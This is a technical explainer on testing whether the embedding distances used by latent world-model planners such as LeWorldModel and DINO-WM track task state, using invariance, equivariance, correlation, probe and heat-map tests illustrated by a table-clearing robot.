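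A baseline is necessary because even an untrained network can have high cosine similarity. Under blur, the untrained network's similarity is 0.91, higher than that of the encoder trained with all alterations, but the trained encoder is more invariant by Mahalanobis distance. The ranking also depends on the measure for viewpoint changes in photographs of materials, where the encoder trained on crops is slightly more invariant by cosine similarity, but the one trained with all alterations is more invariant by Mahalanobis distance.

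More invariance is not always better, because planning requires an encoder that responds to where things are. When Ericsson and Gouk shifted images sideways or up and down, the similarity between the encodings of the original and shifted images was 0.95 for the encoder trained on crops and 0.71 for the one trained on colour changes. The crop-trained encoder was also much worse for locating points on a face. For clearing a table, the colour-trained encoder looks like the better starting point, because it responds less to the colour of the light and more to position.

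Ericsson and Gouk recommend concatenating the embeddings of several encoders, which gave good results across a range of tasks. This works when a model trained on top can learn which entries to use, but a goal distance uses all of them. The squared distance between two concatenated embeddings is the sum of the encoders' separate squared distances, so the planner would respond to everything that any of the encoders responds to.

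### Equivariance and the direction of the shift

An encoder f is equivariant to a scene change T if some fixed rule T′ on embeddings always has the same effect as the change itself:

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)) for every image x.

Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. Researchers can't easily search through every possible T′, so they usually test for the simplest kind, which adds the same vector to every embedding. For each image i, they compute vᵢ = f(T(xᵢ)) − f(xᵢ), and they average the cosine similarity between vᵢ and vⱼ over pairs of images. This average, called the alignment, is 1 if the change always moves the embedding in the same direction and about 0 if the directions are unrelated.

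Bouchacourt and colleagues compared the alignment with a baseline in which they shuffled the entries of the difference vectors. (Their formula subtracts the alignment from the baseline, but they describe higher values as more equivariant, so they probably wrote the subtraction in the wrong order.) In an untrained ResNet-18, a network that applies the same filters at every position in the image, they found equivariance to shifts of the picture but no invariance. An untrained vision transformer, which lacks those sliding filters, showed more invariance and no equivariance to shifts.

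The difference between equivariance and invariance matters to a planner. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers and maps a table with m mugs to (2m, 0). The goal image shows an empty table, so its embedding is (0, 0). A new tablecloth adds (−2, 1) to every embedding. The alignment is exactly 1, so the encoder is perfectly equivariant to the tablecloth. It isn't invariant, because the cloth moves each embedding by about 2.2. Adding a mug moves it by 2, which is less than the cloth does.

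| Scene | Squared goal distance, old cloth | New cloth, old goal photo | New cloth, new goal photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty table | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| One mug | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Two mugs | 16 | 5 | 16 |

With the old goal photo, the planner ranks leaving one mug on the table above clearing it. A new goal photo restores every distance, as it did for the dim lamp. The owner could also measure the shift once and subtract it from later embeddings.

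Real encoders are less regular. *PUG* (2023) used a video game engine to render 70 animals in every combination of 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. It tested nine vision-language models, whose image encoders learned from captioned pictures and so are not purely self-supervised. When the background changed, for example from a village square to a restaurant, the embeddings of different animals moved in similar directions, with an average alignment of 0.78. The average was 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size, and there was little or no alignment for the camera's horizontal angle.

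A rough calculation shows how much alignment the owner's remedies need. Suppose every difference vector has length L and the average alignment is c. If a change affects both the goal image and the current view, the gap between their embeddings changes by vᵢ − vⱼ, which typically has length L√(2(1 − c)). If it affects only one image, subtracting the average shift leaves an error of about L√(1 − c).

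| Change | Alignment | Change in the gap when both images change | Error left after subtracting the average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.78 | 66% of L | 47% of L |
| Texture | 0.15 | 130% of L | 92% of L |
| Size | 0.06 | 137% of L | 97% of L |

When alignment is below 0.5, changing both images disturbs the gap between them more than changing only one. The results in the table are probably too pessimistic for a single robot, because a goal photo and a current view of the same tabletop are much more alike than photos of a penguin and a camel. But they show why we can't rely on a new goal photo to cancel every change.

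Low alignment also doesn't prove that an encoder responds unpredictably. Suppose moving the camera rotated every embedding by a quarter turn. An embedding at (1, 0) would move to (0, 1), a shift of (−1, 1), and one at (−1, 0) would move to (0, −1), a shift of (1, −1). The rule is the same, but the shifts point in opposite directions, so their alignment is −1. If both the goal and the current view turned in this way, the distance between them wouldn't change. *PUG* also cautions that these models place embeddings on a sphere, while the alignment test assumes flat space. Changing both images and recomputing the goal distance is safer than inferring the result from alignment.

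### The answer depends on the layer

During training, contrastive encoders usually have a large network, the backbone, that produces an embedding, and a small network, the projector, that turns this embedding into a second one. Training rewards invariance in the projector's output. Engineers usually discard the projector afterwards because the backbone's output works better for other tasks.

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, compared the two outputs by turning them back into pictures. They trained an image generator to produce several pictures from each embedding. Anything that stays the same across the pictures, such as a dog's pose, must be in the embedding, and anything that varies probably isn't. To check the generator's faithfulness, they passed its pictures back through the encoder. For most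 of the self-supervised encoders they tried, the original photograph was almost always the nearest match.

Then they altered a photograph and checked whether the change appeared in the generated pictures. The backbone's embedding kept information about the object's size, the background colours, and whether the photograph was in colour or greyscale, even though the encoder was trained to ignore such differences. Of these, the projector's embedding kept only the object's size. The choice of embedding therefore determines whether a test finds that this encoder registers background colour.

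This evidence comes from inspecting sample images, and it shows what an embedding contains, not how much each thing contributes to distance. Still, an audit should measure the exact output used to compute the goal distance. For DINO-WM, that output is the grid of patch embeddings, not the single-vector summary, which led to much worse planning on Push-T.

LeWorldModel keeps its projector, and Bhosikar and colleagues note that this can cause another testing error. The projector contains batch normalisation, which rescales each number. During training it uses the average and spread of the batch, the images being processed together, and afterwards it uses stored values. If a tester leaves the network in training mode, an image's embedding will depend on the other images in the batch, and the tester may mistake that for an effect of the lamp.

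### Older findings and the encoders in current planners

The contrastive results don't transfer directly to LeWorldModel, because neither of its two training terms, for prediction and for spreading the embeddings out, pulls the embedding of a photograph towards that of a recoloured copy. MoCo v2 was mostly invariant to exposure, but LeWorldModel may not be.

Bouchacourt and colleagues' broader conclusion, that invariance comes mainly from variation in the training images, seems to hold up better. They compared trained and untrained networks, with and without the usual crops and flips. Training on labelled photographs made the networks steadier under changes of colour and position but less steady under rotation, and the crops and flips added little. The shifted checkerboard floor that disrupted LeWorldModel on Reacher fits this conclusion, since the floor was always the same in training.

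Varying the floor might not be enough to fix it, though. With the labelled photographs, the network has to give objects of one category the same label against many backgrounds, but LeWorldModel has no labels. A floor that differs between recordings but never changes within one is easy to predict from frame to frame, and encoding it would help spread the embeddings out, so the encoder might learn to represent the floor more strongly. Varying the floor within a recording would make it harder to predict, which would reduce the benefit of encoding it.

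*PUG* tests a larger version of DINOv2 than the one DINO-WM uses. This encoder recognised 84.5% of ordinary test photographs, but only 30.9% of rendered objects when the researchers varied the background and 6.1% when they varied the colour of the light. The 6.1% is hard to interpret because the researchers made all the lighting images in an opera house, while most of the other images show a plain salt flat, so the setting may have caused many of the mistakes. These accuracies also don't measure how far the embedding moved.

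Older and newer results are easiest to compare on camera angle. Contrastive encoders were only partly invariant to viewpoint, the vision-language models showed almost no alignment when the camera turned, and V-JEPA 2-AC made errors in the direction of its own movements when the researchers moved the camera. These results come from different measurements of different networks, but none of them justifies moving a camera without testing again.

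### Why one projection cannot remove the block

If a nuisance change always moved the embedding in one direction, an engineer could remove that direction from every embedding. This linear projection replaces each embedding z with z − (u·z)u, where u is the unit vector in that direction. Bhosikar and colleagues tested whether nuisance changes in Push-T move LeWorldModel's embeddings in a consistent enough direction for this to work.

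They estimated the local tangent, which is the direction in which the embedding starts to move when the block moves by a tiny amount. Then they moved the block further and measured the cosine similarity between the tangent and the embedding's actual displacement. If the embedding followed a straight line, the similarity would stay at 1. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows roughly how much of the squared displacement would remain after removing the tangent direction.

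| Block movement | Similarity to the local tangent | Squared displacement left after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 pixels | 0.90–0.93 | 14–19% |
| 8 pixels | 0.82 | 33% |
| 16 pixels | 0.65 | 58% |
| 32 pixels | 0.28 | 92% |

At 32 pixels the displacement is about 74 degrees from the tangent, so removing the tangent direction hardly helps. The similarity also falls when the block turns, from 0.93 at 5 degrees to 0.30 at 45 degrees. The agent's path is much straighter, with a similarity near 0.88 for movements of up to 16 pixels.

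The 52 dimensions that carry most of the response to the block's position also carry much of the response to the agent and 57% of the general variation between scenes. Deleting them would therefore remove much of what the planner needs. Keeping only them would not isolate the block, because most of the agent's effect would remain.

The task is easier within a single scene because the two objects' directions are nearly perpendicular. But the block's direction turns as the block moves, so a projection that fits one scene is wrong for another. Bhosikar and colleagues tried fixed linear edits of the whole encoder, but either a little retraining of the predictor undid the edits or the prediction error rose noticeably. Even after the best linear erasure method was applied, a nonlinear model could still recover the block's position and angle.

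They did not run this test on lighting or background, whose effects on the embedding may be closer to a straight line. Before removing the lamp's effect, an engineer should measure its difference vectors in many scenes and at several brightness levels. If the vectors all point roughly the same way, one projection may remove most of the effect, but it will also remove any task-relevant change along that direction.

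## Comparing distances with the known state of the scene and with probes

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, and a laboratory robot can log its joint angles and track the objects around it. Recordings that include this data allow two tests that need no new images. The correlation test checks whether scenes that differ more in their true state are also further apart in the embedding. The probe test checks whether a small model can predict one attribute, such as a mug's position, from the embedding. An encoder can pass the probe test but fail the correlation test.

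### The correlation test

1. Choose the state variables that matter to the task, and rescale them to the same spread so that centimetres and degrees count equally.
2. Draw many pairs of frames from recordings that the encoder did not see in training.
3. For each pair, compute the squared distance between the embeddings and the squared distance between the states.
4. Rank the pairs by each distance and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

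This rank correlation (Spearman's) is 1 if the two rankings agree, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Comparing ranks is suitable here because a planner also only ranks candidates.

Hu and colleagues ran the test on LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, with 1.12 million pairs for each of five simulated tasks. The tasks were Push-T, Reacher, Cube (an arm moves a cube), Two-Room (an agent passes through a door between two rooms) and PointMaze (a ball travels through a maze). They recorded angles as sines and cosines so that 359° and 1° count as close.

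The choice of variables limits the correlation an encoder can reach. For Cube, the list has nine numbers, three for the cube's position and six for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. Hara and Suzuki (2026) note in *Supervise What Decides Success* that LeWorldModel's evaluation on this task counts only the cube's position. If all nine numbers varied independently and in the same way, a goal distance that followed the cube perfectly and ignored the gripper would have a correlation of about √(3/9), or 0.58. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the list includes variables the task doesn't count.

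### The probe test

For the probe test, the tester freezes the encoder, fits a small model that predicts one state variable from the embedding, and measures its error on frames left out of the fitting. The usual choice is ridge regression, which predicts the variable as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries and penalises large weights. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average).

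A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The table shows Hu and colleagues' probe scores, averaged over each task's variables, next to the rank correlations.

| Task | LeWorldModel, correlation | LeWorldModel, probe R² | DINO-WM, correlation | DINO-WM, probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
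| Cube | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

On Reacher, a linear probe recovers the arm's joint angles from LeWorldModel's embeddings almost perfectly, but the distance between embeddings barely correlates with differences in those angles. On Push-T, the probe is more accurate with LeWorldModel than with DINO-WM, but embedding distance correlates much more strongly with state distance in DINO-WM.

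The averages hide one gap in what LeWorldModel encodes. For Cube, eight of the nine variables score between 0.76 and 0.99, but one of the two numbers describing the gripper's rotation scores −0.26, which is worse than guessing its average value. A tester should therefore report each variable separately.

### Metric leverage

Hu and colleagues explain the disagreement with a quantity they call metric leverage. They describe each embedding by its coordinates along perpendicular directions, the principal components, ordered from the direction in which embeddings vary most to the one in which they vary least. The squared distance between two embeddings is the sum of the squared differences in these coordinates. The metric leverage of coordinate j is its average contribution to that sum for two independently drawn scenes:

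E[(cⱼ − cⱼ′)²] = 2λⱼ,

where λⱼ is the coordinate's variance. The factor of 2 appears because each of the two scenes contributes its own variance to the difference.

Suppose a robot's embedding has two coordinates. One follows the lighting, with a standard deviation of 3, and the other follows the position of a person's hand, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances are 9 and 0.01, so the coordinates contribute 18 and 0.02 to the expected squared distance, and the hand accounts for about 0.1% of it. A linear probe can still recover the hand's position perfectly by rescaling the second coordinate. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between squared embedding distance and squared hand distance is only about 0.001.

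Hu and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 generalises this example. Take any number of state variables, d_q, and any embedding with more entries than that, d_z. However small a correlation you name, there is an embedding that has not collapsed, from which a linear probe recovers the state exactly, and whose squared distances correlate with the squared state distances by less than the amount you named. (This is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which uses the values and not their ranks.) The proof constructs one. It multiplies the state variables by a small number α, stores them in d_q of the coordinates, and fills the remaining coordinates with unrelated values of variance 1. The correlation is then

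1 / √(1 + (d_z − d_q) / (α⁴ d_q)),

which approaches zero as α shrinks, while the probe only has to divide by α.

The formula also gives a baseline for LeWorldModel, whose second training term pushes the embeddings towards equal variance in all 192 directions. Push-T has six state variables, so d_z = 192 and d_q = 6. With α = 1, which means no shrinking, the formula gives a correlation of 0.18. The measured value of 0.13 is fairly close, although the comparison is loose because 0.13 is a rank correlation and the real encoding of the block is curved. Still, an encoder could get a low score merely because six directions carry the listed state and the other 186 carry something else.

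The proposition proves that such embeddings can exist, but it doesn't show that any trained encoder works this way. Metric leverage is also averaged over random pairs of scenes, whereas a planner compares possible outcomes of one scene. If the lighting is the same in the goal photograph and in every forecast, it adds nothing to any forecast's distance to the goal, and the ranking depends on the hand despite its low leverage.

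That changes if the lamp dims after the owner takes the goal photograph. Suppose the dimming leaves a gap of 3 on the lighting coordinate, and one candidate's forecast is off by a further 0.05. Its squared lighting gap is 3.05², or 9.30, compared with 9 for the other candidates, so its cost is 0.30 higher. A hand one standard deviation out of place adds only 0.01. When the lighting gap is large, a slight error in forecasting the lighting can therefore affect the cost more than the hand's position does.

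For this reason, a tester should also correlate the two distances across the candidate plans for one start and one goal. Hu and colleagues prove a guarantee based on that correlation, ρ. If the forecasts are exact, the chosen plan's squared state distance from the goal exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

2s√(M(1 − ρ)),

where M is the number of candidates and s is the standard deviation of their squared state distances from the goal. With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.99, the limit is still about 3.5 standard deviations. The actual loss will often be much smaller, but a correlation short of 1 guarantees little.

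### Does raising the correlation improve planning?

Hu and colleagues tested this by training LeWorldModel in two new ways. Their method, SCALE, adds a training term that rewards correlation between embedding distances and state distances. At each step it samples 4,096 pairs of frames, half from the same short clips and half from different recordings. The comparison method, Aux, uses the same state variables but trains a small extra network to predict them from the embedding. This makes the state easier to recover from the embedding without requiring it to affect the distance. Both methods need the true state only during training, and neither changes the planner's formula.

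Each cell below gives the rank correlation, then the success rate. The researchers searched for plans with a variant of the cross-entropy method and averaged the success rate over five search budgets, ranging from 30 to 9,000 scored candidates per plan.

| Task | LeWorldModel | SCALE | Aux | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13; 63.9% | 0.77; 68.3% | 0.18; 69.1% | 0.70; 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18; 78.8% | 0.53; 81.4% | 0.17; 80.0% | 0.46; 73.3% |
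| Cube | 0.00; 64.3% | 0.56; 70.8% | 0.03; 68.4% | 0.46; 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41; 82.5% | 0.77; 92.7% | 0.41; 83.3% | 0.85; 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52; 80.9% | 0.80; 83.4% | 0.52; 78.7% | 0.50; 90.4% |

SCALE beats plain LeWorldModel on every task. It also does so with the standard cross-entropy method, though on Reacher by only 0.3 percentage points. Aux leaves the correlations almost unchanged and usually helps less than SCALE. These results support Hu and colleagues' claim that planning depends both on whether a probe can read the state and on how much the state affects the distance.

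On Push-T, a larger rise in correlation did not bring a larger gain. SCALE raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.77 and gained 4.4 points, while Aux barely changed the correlation and gained 5.2. Hu and colleagues suggest that Aux's more precise encoding of the block's pose and its slightly better forecasts may matter more on this task.

The correlation also doesn't predict which of two different systems plans better. On Push-T, DINO-WM has a far higher correlation than LeWorldModel but a lower success rate, and its forecast error, relative to its own typical distances, is about eight times as large. On PointMaze, DINO-WM has the lowest correlation of the four and the highest success rate. The correlation test covers only the encoder, so a tester can't use it to compare systems with different predictors.

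Hu and colleagues came closer to measuring influence on distance by fitting probes to only the first few principal components, where leverage is highest. The state was much easier to read from SCALE's leading components than from LeWorldModel's. On four of the five tasks, it was also easier to read from SCALE's leading components than from Aux's, even though probes on Aux's full embedding were very accurate. An attribute that a probe can read only from the whole embedding probably contributes little to the goal distance.

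### Checking a probe

A high R² doesn't guarantee enough precision for the task. If a hand's position varies with a standard deviation of 20 cm, a probe with an R² of 0.98 still has a typical error of 2.8 cm. Hara and Suzuki compared probe error with the tolerance of a simulated cube-stacking task, in which the robot's hand had to finish within 2 cm of its goal. The median probe error was 3.2 cm for LeWorldModel, 3.1 and 2.1 cm for two sizes of DINOv2, and 4.0 cm for V-JEPA 2. The researchers set the 2 cm tolerance themselves, and if they had chosen 4 cm, only V-JEPA 2's median error would have exceeded it, very narrowly. On Push-T, Bhosikar and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe on LeWorldModel with median errors of 1.2 pixels and 1.3 degrees for the block, well within that task's tolerance.

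Improving the readout does not necessarily improve planning. Hara and Suzuki added a training term like the one in Aux, but also applied it to the predictor's forecasts. Training on the hand's position cut the probe error to 0.14 cm, yet hand-only training did not significantly change overall success at stacking. Training on both the hand and the cube raised success from 30% to 35%.

The clearest case is a model trained only on the cube's position. A probe recovered the hand's position more accurately from this model's forecasts than from the ordinary model's, but success fell by 7.9 points in trials that required only moving the hand. Each version was trained only once, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

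Some probe results are also misleading. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a probe fitted on some frames of a recording may look accurate on the others only because they are near-copies. The tester should test the probe on whole recordings that were left out of the fitting. The probe may also rely on something that merely accompanies the attribute. If a person's hand appears only in daytime recordings, a probe can predict the hand's presence from the daylight. Counterfactual renders with and without the hand, under the same light, would expose this.

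A flexible probe, such as a neural network with many weights, may memorise its examples. A control task can check for this. The tester divides the table into small squares, gives each square an arbitrary number, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the number from a picture of a mug on that square. Because the numbers follow no pattern, success on new pictures shows that the probe can memorise a lookup table. Its accuracy on the real attribute is then weaker evidence of how the encoder organises that attribute. The tester can also train the same probe on an untrained encoder as a second baseline, because even a random network passes on much of its input.

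None of these controls shows whether the planner uses the attribute. A more direct check is to erase the attribute from the embeddings and see whether the ranking of the candidates changes. In the two-coordinate example, erasing the hand lowers the expected squared distance from 18.02 to 18, and erasing the lighting lowers it to 0.02.

Erasure is harder in a real encoder, as the failed attempts to remove the block from LeWorldModel's embeddings showed. If the ranking stays the same, the erasure may have been incomplete. If it changes, the erasure may have removed something else that caused the change. Erasing random directions with the same total variance would show how much the ranking changes from losing that much variance, regardless of what it encodes. Another option is to leave the embedding intact and replace only the cost.

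### Replacing only the cost

Singh (2026) made this comparison in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, using a reproduction of LeWorldModel on Two-Room. The planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Forecasting errors seem unlikely to explain the drop, because forecasts 75 steps ahead had only 19% of the error of assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead.

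Singh then compared embedding distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs of positions.

| True distance (arena units) | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The overall Pearson correlation was 0.426. The distance rises steeply at first, is nearly flat from about 80 units, and falls by less than 4% beyond about 120. Because the planner only compares candidates, even this small fall can give a better score to a plan that moves away from a distant goal. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the agent ended further from the goal than it started.

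The embedding contained the position. A ridge probe fitted on 350 positions and tested on 150 others had an R² of 0.9922 and an average error of 1.7 units. When Singh had the planner minimize the distance between the probe's decoded positions instead of between embeddings, success on the distant goals rose from 26% to 88%. Success reached 98% when the planner instead used a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two recorded frames. The encoder, predictor and 50 episodes were the same throughout, so the change in distance measure alone accounts for the difference.

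The second replacement worked less well on the weights that LeWorldModel's developers released. Success rose from 14% to 70% with the position probe but only to 34% with the step estimator. This predictor's forecasts are less accurate. When Singh trained a step estimator on real embeddings alone, its average error was 10.4 frames on real embeddings and 18.0 on forecasts. The version that reached 34% had also trained on forecasts, which closed most of that gap, but planning with it still succeeded far less often than with the position probe. A probe that works on camera images may fail on the forecasts that the planner scores, so a tester should try it on both.

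Singh warns that the study covers one environment and four checkpoints (saved versions of the model), each trained with a single seed. Across the four, success on distant goals rose with the rank correlation between embedding distance and true distance. But the two better checkpoints also differed from the others in how many past frames the predictor used and how the recordings represented actions, so this pattern can't show what caused the poor distances. The cost replacement is stronger evidence, at least for Two-Room.

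### The dispute over 0.13

Singh's curve is relevant to a disagreement about LeWorldModel's correlation of 0.13 on Push-T. Hu and colleagues take such low correlations as a sign that the state of the task can be readable while barely influencing the distance. Bhosikar and colleagues found a similar overall correlation, 0.16, across 6.3 million pairs, but then sorted the pairs by how far apart their true states were.

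| Pairs of scenes | Median block separation | Median embedding distance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest 0.1% | 4 pixels | 8.0 | 0.57 |
| Closest 5% | 14 pixels | 18.5 | 0.41 |
| Farthest 95% | 53 pixels | 19.7 | 0.11 |
| All | 51 pixels | 19.7 | 0.16 |

They conclude that the state strongly affects the distance between similar scenes, and that the overall correlation is low because the distance saturates. Most random pairs are so far apart that their embedding distances are about the same.

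A calculation by Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, may explain this ceiling. LeWorldModel's training pushes its embeddings towards a normal distribution with variance 1 in each of 192 directions. Two vectors drawn independently from that distribution are 19.57 apart on average, with a standard deviation of only about 1. The median distance between unrelated Push-T scenes is 19.7, about the same as for random vectors. Zhao and colleagues point out that training doesn't force distant states to be unrelated in this way, but it doesn't require their distances to reflect progress either.

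Saturation also explains why the correlation is so low even though copying the block's pose reproduced 99% of the squared distance in the swap test. The block's pose accounts for nearly all of the distance between two typical scenes, but moving the block 60 pixels or 120 pixels produces almost the same distance. The correlation test measures whether the distance differs between those two movements.

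The figures by band support Bhosikar and colleagues' explanation, because the correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.41, whereas restricting a sample to a narrow range usually lowers it. But the embedding distance is useful only over a short range. Among the closest 5% of pairs, its median is already 94% of the ceiling, at a block separation of 14 pixels, which is more than the task's tolerance of about 9. Hu and colleagues' practical point also holds, since adding the correlation term improved planning.

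The two explanations for the 0.13 call for different audits. If it arises because the encoder gives the state too little weight, testers can pass or fail the encoder on one overall correlation and retrain it if the score is low. If it is mostly due to saturation, the overall figure mixes a useful short range with a nearly useless long one, and testers need to find where the curve flattens and compare that with how far away the robot's goals will be. The same encoder might then suit a robot that receives a series of intermediate goal pictures but not one that has only a photograph of the finished job. The curve by distance is better to report than a single correlation because it distinguishes the two cases.

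Zhao and colleagues' remedy is a second embedding for distant comparisons. On Reacher, its distances had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the difference in joint angles, compared with 0.19 for LeWorldModel. On Push-T, its distances tracked the block's position better than LeWorldModel's did, but their correlation with the block's orientation was not statistically different.

### When the true distance is the wrong yardstick

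The correlation test assumes that a smaller difference in state means the job is closer to done, which fails when a wall blocks the direct path. In Two-Room, Singh compared pairs of positions in the same room with pairs on opposite sides of the wall that were the same straight-line distance apart. The step estimator's values were 24% higher on average for pairs across the wall, while the squared embedding distance was 4% lower. The position probe measures straight-line distance, so it doesn't account for the wall. It correlated more strongly with straight-line distance than the step estimator did (0.99 against 0.82), but planning with it worked less well.

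In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) rendered a ball at every legal position in a scene and computed each picture's embedding distance to one goal image. They then compared the resulting cost map with the length of the shortest legal path from each position to the goal. With both DINOv2 and I-JEPA, another pretrained image encoder, the embedding distance was often a good guide near the goal, but further away it could be misleadingly low at a spot just across a wall. Anyone with a simulator can make such a map, and unlike a correlation, it shows where the distance is misleading.

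They then fitted a small network that adjusts the I-JEPA embeddings before the planner compares them, leaving the encoder and predictor unchanged. They trained it on the order of frames in the planner's own runs, on the principle that later frames of a successful run are usually closer to the goal. Success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room task and from 82% to 96% in a maze, with 50 cases in each. In the 23 two-room cases where a wall blocked the straight path to the goal, successes rose from 4 to 22. With the wall and door in new places, the cost ordered 85.8% of position pairs correctly, up from 71.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

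The same difficulty arises for robot arms, even without walls. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the real simulator and the embedding distance with the true distance of the hand and objects from their targets. Across sixteen manipulation tasks, a planner that looked five steps ahead succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. The true distance would pass the correlation test perfectly because it is the state distance. Planning with it still often fails on distant targets, partly because an arm may need to move away from the target first, for instance to position its gripper before a grasp.

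A result from SCALE may be another example. When Hu and colleagues increased the weight of the correlation term on PointMaze from 0.03 to 1, success fell from 91.7% to 75.2%, below the 80.2% they got without the term. Forcing the distance to follow straight lines could cause this drop in a maze. However, the figures come from a single training run, and success kept rising with the weight on Two-Room, which also has a wall. Where detours are common, a tester should correlate the embedding distance with the number of steps left to the goal or the length of the shortest legal path.

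### What the recordings leave out

Hu and colleagues' state lists contain positions, angles and the gripper's opening, but nothing about lighting or background, so a high correlation with them doesn't show that an encoder is unaffected by a change of wallpaper. If the wallpaper is the same in every recording, its variance is zero and so is its measured leverage, however strongly the encoder would respond to new wallpaper. Metric leverage therefore depends on the recordings as well as the encoder. The Reacher floor is an example, because its pattern never moved in the training recordings.

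DINO-WM's features may have a similar weakness. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) plotted the first principal component of a PointMaze image's features from DINOv2, which DINO-WM uses, and from the related encoders SimDINOv2 and iBOT. For all three pretrained encoders, this component mostly showed the background and the maze's layout, though they caution that the pattern may not hold for every encoder or environment. They also trained a network to filter the features, which made planning steadier when the background changed. Because of the pattern, they designed the training term that guards this network against collapse to preserve variance only in directions that the background and similar features don't dominate.

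The plots show what the strongest component represents, but they don't measure how much it adds to the goal distance. A background that is identical in the current view and the goal image adds little, even if it dominates the features. That may be why DINO-WM can plan well in PointMaze despite this component. If the background changes after someone takes the goal image, this component could add a lot.

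The owner of the table-clearing robot can partly fill this gap by recording the table at different times of day, with different lamps and tablecloths, and logging these conditions with the mug positions. The owner can then also use the correlation test to check whether lighting affects the distance. Among pairs of frames with the mugs in the same places, embedding distance should have almost no correlation with the difference in brightness.

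## Locating the image regions that drive the distance

The correlation and probe tests cover only logged variables. A map of how much each part of the image contributes to the goal distance can also reveal the effect of things nobody logged, such as a reflection in a window or a poster on the wall. For planners that compare grids of patches, the map requires only the calculations the planner already uses to compute the distance.

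### The exact map for patch grids

DINO-WM's cost is a sum over its 196 patches:

C = ‖ẑ₁ − g₁‖² + ‖ẑ₂ − g₂‖² + … + ‖ẑ₁₉₆ − g₁₉₆‖²,

where ẑₚ and gₚ are the vectors for patch p in the forecast and in the goal image. Each term is one patch's contribution. Laid out in a 14 × 14 grid, the terms form a heat map whose values add up to exactly the number that the planner minimises. V-JEPA 2-AC's L1 cost splits in the same way into 256 cells. Metric leverage averages over many scenes, but this map describes a single pair of images.

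Suppose a person leans into view and covers 6 patches, adding 40 to the squared distance in each, or 240 in total. Dimming the lights adds only 2 per patch, but it affects all 196 patches, so it adds 392. On the heat map, the person appears as six bright squares on a background about a twentieth as bright, so a viewer would probably conclude that the person matters most, although the lights account for 62% of the total. A tester should therefore print the sum for each region (the person, the table, the wall) next to the map.

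(The totals assume that the two changes push the six shared patches in perpendicular directions. If they pushed in the same direction, the distance would rise by a further 107, and if they pushed in opposite directions it would be 107 lower.)

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a factory inspection detector that scores a product photograph by its squared pixel distance from photographs of sound products. Maps of the score mostly highlighted the real defects, but a noticeable part of the score came from background pixels, mostly from fine-grained detail. When the researchers switched to a better resizing method, which smooths such detail away, the share of faulty products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. With the new resizing, an L1 distance did even worse than the squared distance, and a distance based on fourth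 powers did better. The detector compared pixels rather than embeddings, but the arithmetic is the same as in the example of the person and the lights.

Subtracting one candidate's map from another's also helps, because a planner chooses between candidates. Anything that adds the same amount to both cancels out, and the remainder shows which regions drive the planner's choice. If the difference is large on the back wall, which no plan can alter, the wall is affecting the choice. A tester doesn't need a picture of either outcome, because DINO-WM's forecasts are also grids.

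The map shows exactly how much each patch's vector contributes to the distance, but only approximately which part of the image is responsible. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, and in each of its layers an operation called attention updates every patch's vector with information from the other patches. A mug can therefore change the vectors of patches that show only wall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mug adds 30 to each of the 4 patches it covers and 0.5 to each of the other 192. It then adds 120 in the patches it covers and 96 elsewhere, so the map would place 44% of its effect outside the mug. The tester can measure this error by photographing the table with and without the mug and adding up the changes in the map outside the mug's outline.

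The background filter that Toso and colleagues trained shrinks each of the 196 patch vectors separately to 32 numbers, so it keeps the grid. A tester could draw the map before and after this filter to see which regions lose influence on the distance.

LeWorldModel has no such map, because none of the 192 numbers in its embedding belongs to a place in the image.

### Gradients and occlusion

For a single-vector model, a tester has to trace the distance back through the encoder to the pixels. The simplest way is to compute the gradient, which measures how much the distance would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. With f as the encoder and x as the current image, the gradient of the squared distance is

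2 J(x)ᵀ (f(x) − g),

where the matrix J(x) records how strongly each number in the embedding responds to each pixel. Deep learning software computes this in one backward pass through the network.

A gradient measures how the goal distance responds to tiny changes in the image, so it can miss the effect of a large change such as removing a mug. Suppose the distance rises as a mug fades into view but stops rising once the mug is 30% visible. At full visibility, the gradient on the mug is zero, even though removing the mug would lower the distance a great deal.

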